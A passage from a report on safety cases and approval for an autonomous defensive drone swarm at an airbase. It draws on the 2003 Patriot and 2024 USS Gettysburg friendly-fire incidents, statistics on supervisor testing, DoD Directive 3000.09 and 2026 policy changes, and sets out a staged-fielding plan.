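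Operators should still send a stop command without delay when an interceptor is chasing a helicopter. The airbase could let units immediately obey any command that stops or restricts them, and check any command that sends them somewhere against the pre-set limits. It should also test stop commands and mode changes while the units are still regrouping.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People can also trust software too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. The use of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, in the 2003 Iraq war is an example of what such trust can lead to when a crew has about a minute to decide.

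On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the official account, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met these criteria.

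The battery then sent a radio request to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, the military counterpart of a civil transponder, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the crew didn't know about. The battery might still have identified the jet with a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the soldiers couldn't see the wider air picture that might have shown the aircraft was friendly.

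The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, in line with their rules of engagement. The board of inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. They had 12 times as long as the 5 seconds assumed for a decision at the airbase, but extra time is of little use when everything on the screen supports the wrong answer.

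Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board said crews operated the system in a "largely automatic" way, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

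The Patriots did very well against the missiles, with eight successful engagements and a probable ninth. A high interception rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board added that the encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### A cruiser fires on its own side

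In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The captain decided to fire, and the Navy's investigators concluded that this decision was wrong given all the information available.

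The ship's IFF was faulty, but the team on duty didn't know. Investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the data link for sharing aircraft positions were working. After the first report of friendly fire, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

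The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship and poor cohesion across the group. The IFF software problem also affected other ships. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the wider combat system.

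The Patriot cases led to a call for more human control, but the Gettysburg case shows that a human decision is a weak safeguard when the person has wrong information. In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, people didn't know that an identification system had failed. The airbase's safety case therefore needs a claim that the supervisor will find out within seconds if identification stops working.

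The base could put a test transponder on a mast and query it every few seconds. If no reply came, the supervisor would know that the base's own equipment had failed. This test wouldn't reveal a fault in a helicopter's transponder, so the base could also adopt a recommendation made after the Tornado inquiry that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off.

### How much credit the supervisor deserves

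Engineers may want to argue that a mistaken engagement is acceptable because the supervisor will intervene. That happens only if the supervisor has enough time, notices the mistake, makes the right decision and sends a command that takes effect. Suppose there is enough time in 50% of mistaken engagements, the supervisor notices 80% of those, decides correctly in 90% of the cases noticed, and the command works 95% of the time. The share of mistakes stopped is then

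0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 34%.

If the swarm wrongly pursued a helicopter once in 1,000 engagements, the supervisor would only reduce the rate of completed attacks to about 1 in 1,500. If a safety case assumed the supervisor would catch 99% of mistakes, the estimated rate would be 1 in 100,000.

Engineers also can't treat the supervisor and the software as independent, because both may rely on the same wrong information. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of ordinary mistakes but only 20% of those involving a failed transponder. If half of the software's mistakes involve a failed transponder, the supervisor catches 55% overall. The other 45% get through, 4.5 times as many as if the supervisor caught 90% of all mistakes.

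Even when there is enough time to decide, the supervisor should get only as much safety credit as realistic trials support. The supervisor's presence also shouldn't lower the assurance level required of the target-recognition software, because a person who sees little more than the software's label isn't an independent check on it.

### Testing the supervisor

To find out how many mistakes a supervisor catches, the base has to insert some into simulated attacks. The table shows how many inserted mistakes the supervisor would have to catch, without missing any, to support each claim with 95% confidence. The last column assumes that one recommendation in 100 is wrong.

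| Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes caught in a row | Engagements needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 1,400 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 5,900 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 29,900 |

A single miss would raise the number of mistakes needed to support the 90% claim from 29 to 46. With 40 attackers in each exercise, 2,900 engagements would take 73 exercises, which is feasible over a year or so. The 99% claim would take almost 750 exercises, so a figure much above 90% will be hard to justify.

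In real use, mistakes should be much rarer than one in 100, and a supervisor who has seen thousands of correct recommendations may stop looking for them. The base should therefore insert mistakes without warning, in the middle of routine exercises. Making every third recommendation wrong would save time, but the supervisor would soon learn to check everything.

The trials should test the people who will do the job, including at the end of a long shift. The base needs to test several of them, because 29 good results from one person are mainly evidence about that person. In some trials, the number of attackers should jump from 0 to 40, the positions on the screen should be half a minute old, or the identification system should have failed without an alarm. In at least some of the inserted mistakes, the software should label a helicopter as hostile with high confidence.

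Supervisors' own ratings of their workload cannot replace a count of their mistakes. OFFSET's commanders generally rated their workload lower than sensors indicated. On the day of the longest overload, only one scheduled rating coincided with high workload, and the team missed it because of a distraction.

Tests should measure the time to stop a mistaken engagement from the moment the mistake first appears on the screen. A test that starts when the supervisor presses the stop button would leave out a delay like the Gettysburg's five minutes, which is long enough for 20 interceptor pursuits of 15 seconds each.

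The base must also count how often the supervisor stops a correct interception. A supervisor who vetoes every interception will catch every mistake, but the attackers will get through. If the best supervisors catch only 60% of mistakes without weakening the defence, the base can't claim a higher rate in its safety case. The remaining protection has to come from measures that don't depend on the supervisor's attention, such as closing the airspace and refusing to engage anything with a valid transponder signal.

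## Who approves a defensive swarm, and what happens after each change

Someone has to weigh the evidence for the airbase swarm and decide whether the base may use it. Who does this depends on the country, so suppose the airbase is American. According to Human Rights Watch, the US was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Its rules contain an exemption for defences of roughly this kind.

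### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current U.S. Department of Defense rules, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), require every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification, validation and realistic trials against opponents who adapt. The testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which for a swarm means studying the units together. After the first operational trials, developers must test each further change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

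The directive sets no failure rate or minimum number of flights. Tests have to give "sufficient confidence", and mistaken engagements have to fall to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, so the glossary rules out achieving safety by never engaging anything. The officials who approve a weapon therefore have to decide what is acceptable.

Some weapons also need a *senior review*, in which three top Pentagon officials approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In the first round, they check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", such as a passing helicopter, and that the weapon ends any engagement it can't complete within the intended time and area. In the second, they check that operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, that lawyers have finished their review, and that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if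 it does something unintended.

Outsiders can't tell how strict this review is. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Developers therefore have no public example of evidence that satisfied the reviewers.

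An official Pentagon web address has also served the superseded edition of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), so readers should check the date on their copy. The two editions differ on several points that affect a swarm.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent behaviour to analyse | Behaviour caused by complex surroundings | Any unanticipated emergent behaviour |
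| Bases covered by the exemption | "Manned installations" | Installations with personnel, even if the weapon is somewhere else |
| Semi-autonomous armed drones that lose their link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Can't remove the legal review | No stated exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

The newer wording on emergent behaviour suits a swarm better, since units can cause trouble by reacting to each other even in simple surroundings. The older rule on lost links is worth keeping as a local requirement for times when the supervisor approves each target.

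### Does the airbase swarm need a senior review?

The directive exempts some operator-supervised defences from the senior review. The airbase swarm has to meet every part of the exemption.

| Condition | At the airbase | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-supervised | A supervisor can stop the swarm by radio, but not a unit that has lost its link or passed its commit point | Doubtful |
| Engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people | The pre-set limits allow only uncrewed attack drones | Yes |
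| Used for "local defense" | Units stay in an area 4 km across | Probably, though the directive doesn't define the term |
| Intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks" | Automatic mode is only for attacks too fast or too large for the supervisor | Yes, if people follow that rule |
| Static defence of an installation with personnel | People live and work on the base | Yes |

Supervision is the hardest condition to meet. Operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. Under the directive, failures include those caused by jamming and degraded communications. On a strict reading, a unit allowed to fight for 30 seconds without a link is not operator-supervised during that time, while one that stops fighting after 2 seconds comes much closer to meeting the condition.

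The exemption covers time-critical and saturation attacks, which leave a supervisor the least time to intervene. Against a jet-powered drone, the supervisor may have one second to decide, so even a stop button that works perfectly doesn't help much.

The swarm probably qualifies if the base limits automatic mode to such attacks and makes units break off soon after losing their link. If the commander wants the 30-second allowance on the far side of the base, asking for a senior review would be safer. The directive sets up a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs one.

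Qualifying for the exemption would remove only the senior review. The swarm would still need the testing and a legal review, and officials would have to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. The commander couldn't send the interceptors after the people launching the attack without further approval, because the exemption covers only strikes against equipment.

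The exemption applies whether a base is in a desert or 5 km from a town. Exempt swarms skip the senior review, where officials from outside the programme would ask about risks to non-targets. An exempt swarm near a town should therefore get an independent review, even though the directive doesn't require one.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the text, but Bloomberg saw it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg story, a new chapter describes future systems in which AI would start an action and people would monitor it. The chapter suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official responded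 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

This doctrine doesn't change who approves a weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the approval rules in Directive 3000.09. It also ordered a review every year after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the directive's 2023 text remains the best guide.

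Under the memorandum, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make sure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. The update will have to reconcile these two aims. "Controllability" in the memorandum means that people can monitor a system and correct it when needed. An interceptor that lost its radio link would not meet that definition until the link returned.

In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the use of defences against drones, according to a Pentagon announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If an authority doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The military services may not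 repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. The corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews. The guidance requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates this work, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

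### The case for speed and the case against

Delaying a swarm's approval can also lead to deaths. Russia's launches of jet-powered drones more than quadrupled in one month in 2026, so after a year-long review, the evidence for a swarm's safety could concern drones the enemy no longer uses. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Some of the delay also does nothing for safety, because a second identical review is unlikely to find much if another base has already reviewed the same interceptor for the same use.

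Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's autonomous warfare project, want to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat is a demanding test of whether an interceptor can hit its target, but it is a poor way to measure rare accidents, since the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 did very well against missiles.

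Critics doubt that the checks can keep up. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if an update to the directive shortened testing or reduced human judgement. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote in September that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, which may have led to faulty operations.

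The best evidence for this concern comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In February 2026, the oversight list of the Pentagon's independent test office included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic systems with its own operational test authority (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). This could reduce independence further, because the organisation that wanted a swarm could also judge its tests.

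Another Senate provision would keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Congress still hadn't agreed on the defence bill in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Recording the risk of inaction is reasonable only if officials record the risk of acting with the same care, and record both for every decision, including approvals. An official who refuses a request under the November memo has to report the refusal. If the official approves the request and a helicopter crew dies two years later, the connection may be much harder to trace. That gives officials a reason to approve doubtful cases.

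Thirty days is also very little time to collect new evidence. Ten swarms that each practised one interception a day would complete 300. If no two units came too close in any of them, engineers could say with 95% confidence that such an event occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements, but the airbase's limit is 1 in 1,000. The September memo offers a sensible solution, because it allows interim and conditional approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. The base could start with a use that 300 engagements justify and expand it later.

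### British, NATO and UN rules

Britain's defence AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. This report takes these wordings from The Cove, an Australian Army website. None of them specifies whether a person must judge each engagement or only the behaviour of the whole swarm, and neither does the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

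Military airworthiness rules are more concrete about safety. Britain's Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case for an air system and makes a senior officer, called a duty holder, personally responsible for the risk to life. This would suit the airbase, because one named person would have to accept the risk to the town as well as the benefit to the base. NATO's STANAG 4703 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kg. It covers whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but not how 20 of them divide up their targets.

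A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2016, and the UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. The group was discussing a draft in 2025. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the talks had still not met their main goals, partly because countries disagreed about how to define an autonomous weapon. For now, approval of a defensive swarm depends on national rules and existing law.

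Of these rules, the US directive comes closest to dealing with groups. It requires an analysis of emergent behaviour and mentions "networked defense". But officials approve a "weapon system", and the directive doesn't specify whether that means one interceptor or all 20 with their radar and ground software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, target selection and weapons should itself count as a weapon system. The airbase should adopt that view, because if each interceptor were treated as a separate system, all 20 could pass without anyone examining the messages between them.

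### Putting the safety case together

Even when evidence supports each claim in the safety case, engineers have to check that the combined risk is tolerable.

Suppose the base carries out 1,000 engagements a year. With the illustrative figures used for the separation requirement, a collision between units kills someone on the ground once in 10,000 years. For helicopters, suppose the base switches on automatic mode 20 times a year for ten minutes each time. With six helicopters a day passing at random, about 0.83 of them a year would pass while it is on. If the software mislabels 1 helicopter in 1,000, and 1 in 20 has no working transponder, the expected number of mistaken attacks per year is

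0.83 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 ≈ 0.00004,

or one in 24,000 years. Together, the two risks come to one fatal accident in about 7,000 years.

That total depends heavily on the transponders. If helicopter crews switch them off during attacks, the factor of 1/20 no longer applies, and the total rises to one fatal accident in about 1,100 years. The helicopter risk, which was the smaller of the two, would then make up almost 90% of the total. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on how crews behave during an attack than on refining the collision rate.

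The total doesn't yet include the risk from debris after successful interceptions, which could easily be the largest risk to the town. The safety case isn't complete until someone has estimated that risk. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor catches no mistakes, so good results from trials with inserted mistakes would lower the total.

### What a change reopens

Under the directive, a weapon that has passed the senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The number of units isn't on that list. A programme could double a swarm from 20 to 40 drones without changing its code, and nothing on the list would clearly require a new review, although the number of pairs that could collide would roughly quadruple.

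The directive's testing rules may still apply when units are added, because they require extra tests for each new "operating state", meaning the system's status. If each unit has four modes, 20 identical units can be in 1,771 combinations of modes and 40 units in 12,341. Most of the combinations for 40 units would be new. Stating a maximum number of units in the approval would be simpler, though.

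The table shows which parts of the airbase's case would need new evidence.

| Claim | New planning software | 40 units instead of 20 | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units stay inside the area | Stands if the boundary monitor is unchanged | Reopens, because units have less room | Reopens, with a new map and new winds |
| Units don't collide | Reopens | Reopens | Reopens if the area or radio conditions differ |
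| The swarm spares friendly aircraft | Stands if recognition and the engagement rule are unchanged | Reopens if units share labels | Reopens, with different aircraft and routes |
| Debris misses homes | Reopens | Reopens | Reopens |
| The stop command works in time | Reopens if units respond differently | Reopens, with more units to reach | Reopens if hills block the radio |
| The supervisor catches mistakes | Reopens if the swarm behaves differently on screen | Reopens, with more to watch | Reopens if there is less warning |

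**Software updates.** A practical way to test an update is to rerun every simulated attack that ever exposed a fault, add new random ones, and then fly a limited number of engagements. Requiring 3,000 new engagements for every update would leave the software always out of date. Sixty flights without a close approach would show only that the rate of close approaches is below about 5%, so the safety argument must also rely on the simulations and on monitors that the update didn't change. A retrained recognition network deserves less trust than other updates, because retraining can make it worse at recognising helicopters it used to recognise.

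An update may also reach only part of the swarm. At the Orlando light show, a correction reached 498 of 500 drones. If 12 interceptors ran new software and eight ran the old version, they might follow different rules for giving way. The ground station should compare software versions before launch and ground any drone whose version differs from the rest. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

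Moving a swarm to a new site can invalidate its time budget, even if the only difference is a hill that blocks the radar. Suppose radar at the new base detects attackers at 3 km instead of 5. An attacking drone flying at 50 m/s then arrives in 60 seconds. The last kilometre takes 20 seconds, identification 10 and the interceptor's flight 13, which leaves the supervisor 17 seconds, enough for 3 decisions instead of 11. The base would have to use automatic mode more often, which would raise the risk to helicopters even though the defensive drones were identical.

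A new enemy tactic can weaken the safety case even when nobody has changed the swarm. If attackers start using a decoy that resembles a helicopter, the old recognition tests no longer represent the objects the swarm will meet. The directive lists countermeasures among the reasons for a new review. The safety case should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to check its assumptions even if the engineers have nothing new to submit.

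These examples also show why "material change" in the September memo needs a definition before anyone asks for an exception. For a swarm, the definition should cover changes to the number of units, the software version, the map, the radio and the rules for automatic mode. Otherwise, an official facing a 30-day deadline will have to decide what counts.

### Ukraine's faster route

MaXon's interceptor went from prototype to combat in Ukraine in less than a year. The balance of risks there is very different because Russian drones arrive every night, civil airliners have stayed out of Ukrainian airspace since 2022, and a person selects each target. Fielding an imperfect interceptor can save lives under those conditions, and the developers learn what to fix from each attack.

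The airbase couldn't rely on that record alone. Ukraine's published figures include the drones that interceptors destroyed but omit misses, crashes and mistaken pursuits. The interceptors also flew individually, so even a complete record wouldn't show how 20 of them coordinate.

Developers in Ukraine learn from real use within weeks, whereas a conventional programme may wait years for its first operational data. That is one aspect of Ukraine's speed still worth copying, and the airbase can get some of the benefit by starting with a restricted use and recording every flight, including failures.

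### Staged fielding and monitoring in service

The base could widen the swarm's permission in four stages. The numbers are illustrative and come from the tests described earlier.

| Stage | What the swarm may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five unarmed units intercept practice targets | 300 engagements with no two units too close |
| 2 | Twenty unarmed units do the same | 3,000 such engagements, and 300 stop commands obeyed in time |
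| 3 | Twenty armed units defend the side away from the town, with a person approving each target | 29 inserted mistakes caught in a row, and records of where debris fell |
| 4 | Automatic mode in attacks the supervisor can't handle | Continued monitoring |

The second stage would take one swarm about ten months at ten practice engagements a day. If an enemy is already attacking, the commander may not be able to wait. An interim approval could then allow the third stage early, provided it names the missing evidence, keeps the swarm away from the town and expires on a set date. Calling the swarm a prototype wouldn't avoid the approval rules, because under the directive any operational use counts as fielding, even in a prototyping project.

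After approval, the base has to notice when the swarm stops meeting its limits. Suppose units come too close in 1 in 1,000 engagements, the most that the requirement allows. In a month with 83 engagements, the chance of at least one close approach is about 8%, so a single event should lead to an investigation but is only weak evidence that the swarm exceeds the limit. The chance of two or more is only about 0.3%, so after two in a month the base should suspend automatic mode until engineers find the cause. The base also needs a yearly limit on close approaches, because a slow deterioration could produce one event every other month without triggering the monthly rule.

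Monitoring like this requires money and staff, and programmes don't always plan for it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teams follow its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

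The approval for the airbase should therefore name the person who reads the flight records and give that person the power to suspend automatic mode at once. Only the authority that approved the swarm should be able to restore automatic mode, based on evidence that the engineers have fixed the fault. Otherwise a commander expecting an attack that night could restore it just because the base needs the defence.
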